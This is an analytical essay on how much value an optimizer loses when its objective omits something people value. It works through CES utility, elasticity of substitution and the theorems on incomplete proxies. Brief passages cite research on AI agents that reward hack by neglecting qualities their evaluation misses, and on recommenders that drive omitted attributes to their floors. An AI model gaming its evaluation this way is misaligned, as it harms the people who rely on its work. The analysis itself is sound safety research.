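# How much is lost when an objective omits something people value: substitutes, complements and the shape of utility

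## What is lost when an objective leaves something out

An objective is a rule for scoring outcomes, and optimization is the search for the outcome with the highest score. People often optimize objectives that cover only part of what they care about. Schools raise test scores, governments raise GDP, and companies that rank videos raise watch-time. The omission can do little harm or ruin the result, depending largely on whether the things people value can substitute for one another, as when more comfort makes up for less freedom or more wealth for fewer friends. This matters most when the optimizer is powerful, so the question comes up throughout the AI safety literature. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known answer in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, where he claims that value is fragile and that losing one of several dimensions would make the future worthless.

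### The basic terms

An *attribute* is one thing people value that can vary in amount, such as health, friendship or novelty. *True utility* is the function that ranks states of the world by everything that matters to the people concerned. Hardly anyone could write that function down, so an optimizer works from a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for it. An *omission* is the absence of an attribute from the proxy, so the optimizer gives that attribute no weight. Later work builds on the formal model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), which gives the example of a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so they put revenue and engagement into the proxy and omit the other two. *Optimization's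 Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) separates careless omissions from deliberate ones, where the designers know what they are ignoring, a distinction that affects blame but not how the loss is calculated.

The *floor* of an attribute is the lowest level it can fall to. Its *marginal utility* is the extra utility from adding a little more of it, given how much there already is.

An omitted attribute can suffer even when the proxy contains nothing against it, because it competes with other attributes for resources. Suppose the optimizer has a fixed stock of money, time or land, and that keeping any attribute above its floor uses some of that stock. Resources spent on the omitted attribute add nothing to the score, so a thorough optimizer will move them to attributes inside the proxy until the omitted one reaches its floor. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes the computer scientist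 Stuart Russell making this point: such a system will often push the variables outside its objective to extreme values. An omitted attribute can last, however, if it serves the proxy. A hospital that maximizes survival has reason to let its nurses sleep, because more patients die when nurses are tired. A weak optimizer may also stop long before it pushes any attribute to its floor.

Leaving something people value out of an objective is different from giving it the wrong weight, but either mistake can reduce it to nothing. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that runs a restaurant and has learned to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it trades them off at the wrong rate, the option it ranks highest can be to buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction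 drop to nothing.

### Ten units and two goods

A small example shows how much the form of true utility matters. Suppose an optimizer has ten units of a resource to divide between two goods, x and y. One unit of the resource produces one unit of either good, and neither amount can fall below zero. The goods matter equally, so no division is better than five of each. If the proxy omits y, the optimizer puts all ten units into x.

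| True utility | Five of each | Ten and zero | Fall in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 10 | none |
| √(x + y) | 3.16 | 3.16 | none |
| √x + √y | 4.47 | 3.16 | 29% |
| x · y | 25 | 0 | all of it |
| min(x, y) | 5 | 0 | all of it |

If utility is x + y, the goods are perfect *substitutes*, so more of one fully makes up for less of the other and the omission is harmless. If utility is min(x, y), the smaller of the two amounts, the goods are perfect *complements*, like left and right shoes, and any amount of one is worth nothing without the other.

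The sum of square roots lies in between. The first unit of y adds 1 to utility, while the tenth unit of x adds only 0.16. Taking away all five units of y lowers utility by 2.24, and the five extra units of x add 0.93, so utility falls from 4.47 to 3.16.

The 29% figure means little until something fixes the scale of utility. Squaring the function √x + √y leaves the ranking of states unchanged, but utility then falls from 20 to 10, a loss of half. Gambles are one way to fix the scale. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-run future could be, counts one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the better one, with extinction otherwise, is preferable to the worse one for certain. Another way is to measure the loss in resources. Five units split evenly between x and y give √2.5 + √2.5 = 3.16, the same utility as ten units when y is missing.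 The *retained share*, the fraction of resources that would do as much good if well spent, is therefore one half on any scale. It is 1 for the perfect substitutes and 0 for the shoes, and between those ends it depends on a single number, the elasticity of substitution.

Whether omission is harmless under x + y also depends on whether the resource turns into either good at a constant rate. Neth keeps true utility at x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, but makes each further unit of a good require more of the resource than the last. The feasible states are those where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each good, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that ignores beauty ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so more than a third of the total is lost even though the two goods are perfect substitutes in value. An estimate of loss therefore needs to account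 for both the trade-offs people would accept and the trade-offs that are feasible.

### Four properties that come apart

People who argue about omission tend to confuse four properties of a utility function. A function is *concave* when it has diminishing returns, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. It is *bounded above* when utility cannot exceed some ceiling, and *bounded below* when utility cannot fall below some floor. It is *complementary* when each good is worth little without the others. All four can sound like the idea that a good life needs a bit of everything, but only complementarity means that.

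Omitting an attribute does not always cause a loss when utility is concave. The function √(x + y) has diminishing returns in the total, but omitting y causes no loss because x can fully replace it. Diminishing returns make an omission cause a loss only when they apply to each attribute separately, as in √x + √y. Complementarity does not require concavity either. With y held at five, x · y rises by five for every unit of x, no matter how many units there already are, but the product is zero whenever y is zero.

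A ceiling on utility limits how much good the favored attributes can do, so the optimizer may keep putting resources into them after they have stopped helping. The ceiling does not limit the harm from what the objective omits. Forethought considers views on which the good things in a civilization add up toward a ceiling while the bad things count separately. On a natural way of modeling such a view, a future falls short of "mostly great" if as little as one part in 10^22 of its resources goes to bad things.

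A lower bound on utility limits how bad the worst state can be, but not how close to that state an omission leads. The function min(x, y), for example, cannot go below zero, and the omission reduces it to zero. Neth makes a related point by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that lies between 0 and 1. The optimizer that ignores beauty still chooses the wrong state, but on the new scale utility falls only from about 0.999 to 0.986. The ranking of states is the same, but someone who took the new scale literally, as a guide to gambles, would hardly mind the omission.

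*Additive utility* is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. An objective that omits an attribute loses only that attribute's term, but the loss can still be enormous. Under ln x + ln y, utility falls without limit as y approaches zero. Since ln x + ln y equals ln(x · y), this sum ranks states exactly as the product does. Writing utility as a sum therefore does not limit the loss unless the terms are bounded below.

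### Sums and products of the same terms

Suppose that n attributes matter equally, and that each contributes a term that rises from 0 at the attribute's floor and levels off just below 1 when there is plenty of it. If the score is the average of these terms, a world with plenty of everything scores about 1, and reducing one attribute to its floor lowers the score by about 1/n, or a tenth if there are ten attributes. If the terms are multiplied instead, the same reduction lowers the score to zero.

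The claim that human values are many and that each saturates is therefore consistent with a loss of either 10% or 100% when an objective omits one of ten attributes. The dispute is over whether the attributes combine more like an average, which gives the smaller loss, or a product, which gives the larger. The 10% figure also assumes that only one attribute is omitted. If the proxy includes only one of the ten, the average falls by 90%. For a product, the loss depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. If it can't fall below 0.1, the product keeps a tenth of its value.

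Forethought leans toward multiplying factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, at least as a model. Six factors scored at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. If five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 and the expected product is about 0.03. These numbers follow from the choice to multiply, so they illustrate the view but don't support it. As support, Forethought suggests that someone whose life goes well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain may be nearer in well-being to the median person than to people for whom everything goes well. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that such a life is worth nothing.

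The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries, has several of these properties in one formula. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the index combines health, education and income. Income enters as a logarithm, so it has diminishing returns, and income above $75,000 a head doesn't count. Each component has a floor, called a "natural zero", which is 20 years for life expectancy. The education component averages the schooling adults have had and the schooling children can expect, which treats the two as perfect substitutes. The index then combines the three dimensions using a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. It previously used an ordinary average for this step, and VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the change was meant to stop treating the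 three dimensions as perfect substitutes.

Benin's Human Development Index shows how the loss from a missing component depends on the way components are combined. In 2023 Benin scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, and the geometric mean of these gives an index of 0.515. If adult schooling were zero, the index would fall only to about 0.46, because children's schooling makes up for much of the loss. If health were zero, the index would be zero, whereas an ordinary average of the three dimensions would keep 60% of its value. But a life expectancy of 20 years scores zero only by convention. UNDP chose that floor because no country in the twentieth century fell below it, not because anyone had found that lives in such a country would be worthless. Any claim that a missing attribute destroys all value raises the same question of how the zero was chosen.

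### Two baselines for the loss

Writers on this subject measure loss from different baselines. Some compare the outcome with the best attainable state, and others compare it with the status quo before optimization began. Neth defines both measures, calling them "ideal" and "actual" proxy loss respectively. Actual loss is never larger than ideal loss, because the status quo can be no better than the best attainable state.

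Whether an optimizer leaves a world worse off can depend on whether the result is compared with the best attainable outcome or with the starting point. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the optimizer that ignores beauty always ends at a total of 4.25, which is 2.39 below the best attainable. If the world started with 3 of each, it has also lost 1.75 compared with where it was. If it started with 2 of each, it has gained 0.25, and the people in it have some reason to be glad of the optimizer even though it ignores beauty. When the goods are complements, with utility min(x, y), any world that began with even a little of both ends up worse off than it started.

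Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when optimization leaves people worse off than they were initially. Forethought sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, so a future far better than the present can still count as losing most of the achievable value. The same outcome may therefore look alarming on one baseline and mild on the other.

### What evidence could settle the matter

Theorems can establish which outcomes follow from which assumptions about utility, costs and floors, but finding out whether human values meet those assumptions requires asking people or observing them. Thought experiments about a life or a world with exactly one thing missing directly address the zero point, where substitutes and complements differ most, but they rely on intuitions about cases nobody has lived through. Surveys of life satisfaction include people who have lost a spouse, a job or their health,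 and can in principle show how much income would offset the loss. However, these people have seldom lost all of an attribute, and they have had time to adapt.

Health researchers ask people to value states in which one dimension, such as pain or mobility, is at its worst and the rest are fine, which is similar in form to the two-good example. Economists ask how much people would pay to keep a whole good, or how much they would accept to give it up. A finite answer would suggest that other things can make up for the good. A refusal to name any sum might mean that it is an *essential good*, one whose complete absence nothing can make up for, or it might only be a protest at the question. Market data give the most reliable estimates of substitution, but they record choices by people who have some of everything, and the functions in the table above can look similar in that range yet differ completely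 at zero. A proxy can also leave out people instead of attributes, and then the loss depends on the *social welfare function*, the rule that combines the welfare of many people into one ranking of outcomes.

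## How the elasticity of substitution sets the size of the loss

The *elasticity of substitution* (σ) describes how quickly the terms of exchange between two goods worsen as one of them becomes scarce. If x and y matter equally, a person would trade small amounts of x for y at a rate of (x/y)^(1/σ). Someone with four times as much x as y would therefore give up x for y at two to one if σ = 2, four to one if σ = 1, and sixteen to one if σ = 0.5. Perfect substitutes have an infinite σ and always exchange at one to one. As σ approaches zero, no realistic amount of x makes up for a shortage of y.

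For most utility functions σ changes from one combination of goods to another. *CES utility*, short for constant elasticity of substitution, is the family in which it stays the same everywhere:

U = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Each xᵢ is the amount of a good, each aᵢ is its weight, and ρ is at most 1. *Ranking via Arrow-Debreu Equilibrium* (2009) gives the three special cases in the first, third and last rows below. The weights here add up to 1.

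| ρ | σ | Utility | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | weighted sum | linear |
| 1/2 | 2 | square of the weighted sum of square roots | none |
| 0 | 1 | weighted product | Cobb-Douglas |
| −1 | 1/2 | weighted harmonic mean | none |
| −∞ | 0 | smallest amount | Leontief |

The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, so Cobb-Douglas utility is its limit as ρ approaches 0. When ρ is close to 0, x^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln x. The logarithm of U is then close to the weighted sum of the logarithms of the goods, which is the logarithm of a weighted product. When ρ is very negative, the smallest amount dominates the sum. With ρ = −10, an amount of 1 contributes 1 and an amount of 2 contributes about 0.001, before weighting.

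Economists developed this formula to describe production. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow presented it in a 1961 paper on how far capital can replace labor, but Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, lists uses of it from 1954 and 1956. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) treats it as a case of multiple simultaneous discovery. The formula also works for utility because combining goods into well-being has the same mathematics as combining inputs into output. It is convenient because one number, σ, covers every case from perfect complements, such as left and right shoes, to perfect substitutes, but this convenience is not evidence that σ is constant for human values.

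### When a good is essential

Under CES utility, a good with positive weight is essential exactly when σ is at most 1. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so a missing good adds zero to the sum and the other goods can still provide utility. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so x^ρ grows without limit as x approaches zero. The sum then becomes infinite, and raising it to the negative power 1/ρ gives zero utility. If σ equals 1, utility is a product, so a single zero factor makes it zero.

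If y is removed altogether from the earlier example of five units each of two equally weighted goods, restoring the original utility would take twenty units of x in total at σ = 2 and 10,240 at σ = 1.1. At σ = 1, no amount of x would be enough.

No finite amount of x can make up for losing y entirely when σ is 1 or less, and when σ is below 1 the same is true of some partial losses. At σ = 1, cutting y from 5 units to 0.05 is tolerable if x rises to 500, but at σ = 0.5 no finite amount of x can make up for even halving y.

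Under CES utility, the first bit of a good is worth an unlimited amount of everything else at every finite σ, including 2 and 11, so this property doesn't show that the good is essential. Feenstra (2009), in *Measuring the Gains from Trade under Monopolistic Competition*, makes the equivalent point about prices. No finite price reduces demand for a CES good to zero, yet the area under the demand curve is finite when σ exceeds 1. Buyers' gain beyond what they pay is 1/(σ − 1) times their spending on the good. The gain is a tenth of the spending at σ = 11, equal to it at σ = 2 and ten times as much at σ = 1.1.

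Feenstra excludes values of σ from 0 to 1 because the gain from a new good would be infinite there. Matsuyama and Ushchev (2023), in *Love-for-Variety*, likewise assume that no single input is essential. These choices are reasonable for studying trade, but they mean that this literature can't be used as evidence that the things people value are inessential, since it assumes this.

### The retained share

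When σ exceeds 1, a short calculation gives the loss from an omission. Suppose n goods matter equally, with every weight set to 1, and one unit of resource buys one unit of any good. The best use of a budget B is to buy B/n of each. The sum inside the brackets is then n(B/n)^ρ, so utility is B · n^(1/ρ − 1). Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, the exponent 1/ρ − 1 equals 1/(σ − 1), and the best attainable utility is

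B · n^(1/(σ − 1))

An optimizer whose proxy covers only k of the goods divides the same budget among those k and reaches B · k^(1/(σ − 1)). The retained share R is the fraction of the budget that would do equally well if spent on all n goods, so R · n^(1/(σ − 1)) = k^(1/(σ − 1)), which gives

R = (k/n)^(1/(σ − 1))

| σ | 9 of 10 goods | 5 of 10 goods | 1 of 10 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
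| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.001 | one ten-billionth |
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the elasticity of substitution σ is 11, an objective could omit nine of the ten things people value and still do as much good as spending 79% of the resources well. When σ is 1.1, omitting just one of the ten wastes about two thirds of the resources, and when σ is 1.01, it wastes all but about 0.003% of them.

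The exponent grows so fast near σ = 1 that a small error in σ there can completely change the calculated loss. Errors of that size are common in economists' estimates of σ. For capital and labor in the American rubber industry, the estimates that Nerlove collected run from 0.40 to 1.48, so some imply that both inputs are essential and others imply that neither is.

The goods need not matter equally. Feenstra proves a more general result about the cost of living, which implies that k/n can be replaced by the share of spending that the retained goods would receive if nothing were missing. The number of goods then doesn't matter. If people would ideally devote 30% of their resources to an attribute that the proxy omits, the retained share of utility is 0.70 at σ = 2, 0.49 at σ = 1.5 and 0.03 at σ = 1.1. Trade economists use the same formula to calculate what a country would lose by closing its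 borders, with domestic goods as the ones that remain. The formula also applies to people if a social welfare function combines their welfare in the CES form.

These figures assume that the optimizer divides resources sensibly among the goods it counts. A proxy that simply adds up the amounts of nine goods gives the same score to every way of dividing the budget among them, so the optimizer might put everything into one good. At σ = 2, the retained share would then be 0.10 instead of 0.90, and the proxy's treatment of the nine goods it includes would cause far more of the loss than its omission of the tenth.

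The figures also assume constant costs. Costs rise in the earlier example of happiness and beauty, and the retained share is about 0.37, whereas the formula would give 1 with σ infinite. The 0.37 counts only resources spent beyond the point where there is no happiness or beauty.

### An exact zero and a small remainder

Now suppose the omitted good keeps 1% of the amount it would have in a balanced allocation, instead of disappearing completely, and the other nine goods share the rest of the budget equally. Doubling every good doubles CES utility in the form given above, so each number below is both a fraction of the best attainable utility and a retained share.

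| σ | Omitted good at zero | Omitted good at 1% of its balanced level |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

As σ falls toward 1, the values in the column for an exact zero collapse, while those in the column for a 1% remainder decline gradually, even past that point. At σ = 1 the omitted good is essential by definition, yet a hundredth of its normal amount preserves more than two thirds of the value, and even a ten-billionth preserves 11%. This is because the good enters the product with an exponent of only one tenth, and the tenth root of a very small number can be fairly large.

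But when σ is well below 1, utility falls almost in proportion to what is left of the scarcest good. At σ = 0.5, keeping 1% of that good preserves 9% of the value, and keeping 0.01% preserves about 0.1%.

Knowing that an attribute is essential therefore isn't enough to tell how bad it is to neglect it. If σ is close to 1, the size of the loss depends almost entirely on whether the optimizer can eliminate the attribute or only make it rare. A society organized without any regard for friendship would presumably still contain some friends. If σ is 0.5 or lower, a few remaining friendships would do little to reduce the loss, so the difference between rarity and absence matters less in practice.

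### Why the loss is measured in resources

The retained share is a version of a measure of waste in a badly arranged economy that Debreu proposed in *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization* (1951). It doesn't depend on the scale of utility, because it only requires finding two equally good allocations, and these stay equally good under any change of scale that preserves the ranking.

Percentage losses in utility lack this property. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (2024), which uses CES utility to combine several objectives into one, includes a parameter κ between 0 and 1 that in effect raises the whole function to the power κ. This changes the utility values but not the ranking of outcomes. The earlier function √x + √y, which fell by 29% when the proxy omitted y, is the case σ = 2 with κ = 1/2. With κ = 0.1, the same omission would lower utility by only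 about 7%, but the retained share would still be one half.

The two kinds of number measure different things, so both are useful. A retained share of one half means that the omission is as bad as losing half of all resources, but it doesn't measure how bad that loss would be. We can work that out from people's attitudes to gambles. Suppose someone could exchange what they have now for an even chance of having more resources or none at all, with the resources always well spent. Someone with κ = 1 would accept if winning at least doubled their resources, while someone with κ = 1/2 would accept only if winning at least quadrupled them. The second person has more reason to think that half of the resources would provide most of the value.

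### Subsistence levels

CES utility puts the point of ruin, if there is one, at an amount of exactly zero. For food or water that is clearly wrong, because people die while they still have a little. The *Stone-Geary* function deals with this by subtracting a subsistence level m from each good before multiplying:

U = (x₁ − m₁)^a₁ · (x₂ − m₂)^a₂ · …

People with these preferences first buy the subsistence amount of everything and then divide what is left of their budget in fixed proportions. The health component of the Human Development Index works in much the same way, since the formula subtracts 20 years from life expectancy before multiplying.

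The same subtraction inside a CES function can make a good essential even when σ is above 1. Suppose there are ten units to divide between x and y, σ is 2, and people need one unit of y to survive. Utility is (√x + √(y − 1))², and the best division is 4.5 units of x and 5.5 of y. If the optimizer omits y and puts all ten units into x, but something else keeps y at exactly 1, the retained share is about 0.56. If y falls below 1, the function is undefined, which is most naturally read as everyone being dead.

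The elasticity is no longer constant in this example. It is about 1.8 at the best division and about 0.36 when y has fallen to 1.1. Someone who measured 1.8 while both goods were plentiful and then applied the retained-share formula would expect a complete loss of y to leave 38% of the value, when it would actually leave none.

A negative subsistence level has the opposite effect. It can represent a stock of the good that the optimizer cannot remove, such as the beauty of the night sky. Let utility be x · (y + 0.1), with ten units to divide as before. The stock equals only 1% of the budget, but with it an optimizer that ignores y retains 19% of the value instead of none. Subsistence levels can therefore matter as much as σ, and they are often easier to find out.

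### Goods that come in groups

A single σ also implies that any two goods replace each other equally well, which is hard to believe when the goods include chess, tennis and physical safety. *Nested CES utility* assigns each good to one group and uses one value of σ for substitution within the group and another for substitution between groups.

Suppose ten equally weighted goods form two groups of five, perhaps five kinds of close relationship and five kinds of bodily well-being. Let σ be 2 within each group and 1 between them. The damage then depends on where the omissions fall:

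| Goods omitted | Retained share |
|---|---|
| One | 0.89 |
| Five, split two and three between the groups | 0.49 |
| Eight, four from each group | 0.20 |
| Five, all from the same group | 0 |

A proxy that omits eight goods can therefore do better than one that omits five, if it keeps at least one good from each group. On this view, people who design an objective should worry less about how many goods it omits than about whether it omits a whole group.

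Groups can also work the other way around, with complements inside each group and substitutes between groups. A meal needs all of its ingredients, but a concert might make up for a spoiled meal. Suppose two groups have σ = 0 inside each and σ = 2 between them. Omitting one ingredient reduces its group's value to zero and leaves the other group intact. The proxy does not reflect this loss, so the optimizer keeps putting resources into the first group's other ingredients, and the retained share is 0.25. It would be 0.5 if the optimizer moved those resources to the intact group.

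*Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) uses another arrangement to model how firms depend on their suppliers. In its main CES version, each supplier's input has a 1% chance of being essential. The essential inputs combine with ρ = −1, so σ is 0.5, and the others add up. The 1% is a modeling choice and concerns firms, but human values could have a similar structure, with many replaceable things and a few vital ones. If each attribute independently had a 1% chance of being essential, a proxy that omitted ten attributes would have about a 10% chance of omitting at least one essential one. The typical omission would cause little loss, and the average loss would come almost entirely from the rare omissions of essential attributes.

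### When one elasticity is not enough

Even if goods are symmetrical, with no groups and no subsistence levels, the elasticity between them may not determine the loss from removing some. Matsuyama and Ushchev study how much people gain from having more kinds of goods when the total quantity stays the same. Under CES utility, a 1% increase in variety is worth about 1/(σ − 1) percent more output or well-being, which gives the exponent in the retained-share formula. Outside CES, the gain can be larger or smaller than this.

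Suppose the same ten goods serve two purposes that each take half of all spending, with σ equal to 1.1 for one purpose and 2.9 for the other. The retained share for nine of the ten goods is 0.57, because the correct exponent is the average of 1/(σ − 1) over the two purposes, which is about 5.3. Someone who measured demand when all the goods had equal prices would find an elasticity of 2, the average of the two. The CES formula would then give an exponent of 1 and a retained share of 0.90. Matsuyama and Ushchev prove that the CES formula always understates the value of variety for mixtures of this kind, and that there is no limit to the size of the error.

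Their analysis also covers preferences under which goods become easier to replace as more kinds are available. Many economists find this more plausible than CES, under which a tenfold increase in variety is worth the same proportional gain whether people start with one kind of good or a thousand. One example is the *translog* cost function, a standard alternative to CES in studies of demand. With translog, the first few omissions do less harm than under CES, and the last few do much more. If the elasticity is 2 when all ten goods are present, their formulas imply a retained share of 0.95 for nine goods, 0.61 for five and 0.01 for one, compared with 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 under CES.

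## Theorems on optimizing an incomplete objective

The retained-share formula depends on a particular utility function and constant costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume neither and ask what must happen to true utility when an optimizer pursues a proxy that leaves something out.

### The model

A state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L. True utility U rises with each attribute. A cost function C also rises with each attribute, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute has a lower bound. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes. All three functions are continuous.

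The optimizer starts from an initial state and moves through feasible states. In the long run, the proxy must approach its highest feasible value, or grow without limit if it has none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route or the speed, so their results describe only where optimization ends up. Neth points out that the attributes can be almost anything, including the welfare of different people.

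### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 is the simpler of the two main results. If the optimizer settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there.

The proof formalizes the earlier point about competition for resources. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could raise the proxy further by moving resources away from that attribute.

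Because this argument doesn't depend on true utility, Neth extends the theorem to proxies that people don't value at all. Suppose people care only about x but optimize y because the two have usually been correlated. The optimizer will still drive x to its minimum, because x uses resources that could go to y. This helps explain why a measure that correlates well with what people care about can stop doing so once someone optimizes it.

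The proof requires every attribute to use up resources on balance. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a distinction from economics in which two tasks are substitutes in cost if effort on one raises the cost of the other, and complements in cost if it lowers it. A strong enough complement can save more resources than it uses. If this is true of nurses' rest, for example, cutting their sleep frees no resources, and the theorem no longer applies. Complements in cost therefore protect an omitted attribute, unlike complements in value, which make its loss worse.

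The proof also assumes that the optimizer gives the omitted attribute no weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study AI agents that give some weight to their evaluation and some to what their designers want. They adapt a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, about workers who neglect tasks that are hard to measure, to prove that such an agent puts less effort than it should into the qualities that the evaluation misses. The agent still puts some effort into every quality if the first bit of effort on each is extremely productive, which is called the *Inada condition*. Otherwise, it may put none into some of them.

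Even a modest weight on a good can help a lot. In the earlier example with ten units and utility √x + √y, an optimizer that gives y half its proper weight puts eight units into x and two into y. The retained share is then 0.90, compared with 0.50 when y has no weight.

### When the loss has no limit

When an attribute is at its minimum, the loss may be small or even zero. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large.

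Neth's Compactness condition requires that, for every utility level u, the states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u form a *compact* set, which for sets like these means closed and bounded. Continuity already makes the set closed, so it only remains to check that it is bounded. Roughly, it is bounded if a large enough change to the world, in any direction, either violates the cost constraint or brings utility below u. The condition ignores the floors, so the set can include states below them.

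If Compactness holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any utility level u, optimization eventually lowers true utility to u or below, provided that the lower bound on an omitted attribute is low enough. Without Compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

The proof that Compactness leads to unlimited loss runs as follows:

1. Take the set of affordable states that are at least as good as u. Because the set is compact, one of its members has the highest proxy value in the set.
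2. Starting from that state, lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one. This is possible if the floor is low enough.
3. The new state has a higher proxy value than anything in the set. An optimizer that keeps approaching the highest feasible proxy value must therefore leave the set for good, and every affordable state outside it is worse than u.

For the converse, suppose one of the sets is unbounded. Then some sequence of states sends an attribute toward plus or minus infinity while utility stays at or above u. If the attribute grows without limit, a proxy made of that attribute alone can rise forever while true utility keeps returning to u or better. If it falls without limit, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build a suitable proxy from all the other attributes. This half of the proof assumes that attributes have no lower bound.

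Neth gives a case in which Compactness fails. Utility is x + 2y, and x + y can be at most 5. A state with x at −96 and y at 50 is allowed and has a utility of 4, and x can keep falling while y rises without limit. A proxy that counts only y does no harm here, because a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and uses the same share of the limit, so the best state has x at its floor anyway.

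But in the same example, a proxy that counts only x does a lot of harm. With both floors at zero, optimizing it gives a utility of 5 when 10 was possible, and if the floor of y drops to −100, utility drops to −95. So when Compactness fails, the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for at least one proxy, but the designers may have chosen a different one.

In a published review for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer restated Theorem 2 as the near-tautology that moving arbitrarily far does arbitrary damage unless there is some way to move arbitrarily far without that damage. The same reviewer thought the result depended heavily on the assumption that everything strictly increases in every attribute. Both comments seem largely right, but the theorem is still useful because it reduces a vague worry to two questions: whether large changes to the world are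 always bad or infeasible, and how low the attributes can fall.

### Sensitivity

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a sufficient condition based on what they call *sensitivity*. The sensitivity of an attribute is its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity measures how much utility would rise if that attribute received a little more of the resource. Sensitivity can fall because people care less about each further unit, or because each further unit takes more of the resource.

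Under their Proposition 1, Compactness holds if three things are true:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute increases, and it tends to zero.
- Utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- The marginal cost of every attribute always stays above some fixed positive number.

Some attributes can't keep rising forever unless others fall. Lowering the others frees resources, but using those resources on the rising attributes adds less and less utility, because their sensitivity tends to zero. The sensitivity of the falling attributes doesn't shrink, so past some point each exchange loses at least a fixed amount of utility, and the total loss grows without limit.

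The conditions of Proposition 1 are stronger than they look, because they in effect assume that each attribute, taken alone, can become bad enough to outweigh any fixed amount of good elsewhere. If an attribute's sensitivity never shrinks as the attribute falls, and each unit given up frees at least a fixed amount of resources, then each unit given up also lowers utility by at least a fixed amount. Every term in the sum must therefore fall without limit as its attribute falls.

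Proposition 1 also requires additive utility, which the same NeurIPS review calls an incredibly strong assumption. When utility is additive, no ingredient needs another to be valuable. The unlimited loss comes instead from terms in the sum that have no lower limit. The proposition therefore doesn't support the idea that value collapses when one ingredient is missing, although people sometimes cite the paper for it.

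### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorems with their content recommender, whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts may total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space.

The best state has 5 of each attribute, since 4 × 5² = 100, and its utility is 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimizer takes diversity and well-being to zero and raises the other two to √50, or about 7.07 each. True utility is then about 14.1.

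| Attributes in the proxy | True utility | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 |

The loss with two attributes is 29%, the same as for √x + √y in the ten-unit example, because the two problems have the same form. Let r be the resources an attribute uses, which equal the square of the attribute's level. The resources can then total at most 100, and each attribute contributes √r to utility. Needing more resources for each extra unit has the same effect as diminishing returns, and the problem becomes CES utility with σ = 2. The retained share in the table is therefore k/n, the fraction of attributes that the proxy includes.

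As with happiness and beauty, the omission causes a loss even though the attributes are perfect substitutes in value. Here it halves the effective resources, which is a serious loss but far from a total one.

The example also shows how a bad proxy can look good if judged by its early results. Suppose the recommender starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being. The squares total 80, so some capacity is idle, and true utility is 16. If the optimizer treats the two attributes within each pair alike, it first uses up the idle capacity and then takes resources from diversity and well-being. Utility rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5, then falls to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a curve of roughly this shape, with an early gain, a plateau and a fall.

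They also say the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but it does so only while the amounts are not negative. The square of −5 is 25, so under this constraint a negative amount of well-being uses up resources instead of freeing them. The optimizer therefore gains nothing by going below zero, and utility ends at 14.1 however low the floors are.

The loss becomes unlimited only with a different cost function. Suppose a positive amount still uses resources equal to its square, but each unit below zero frees one unit of resources.

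| Floor of the two omitted attributes | Each included attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| −10 | 7.7 | −4.5 |
| −100 | 12.2 | −175.5 |

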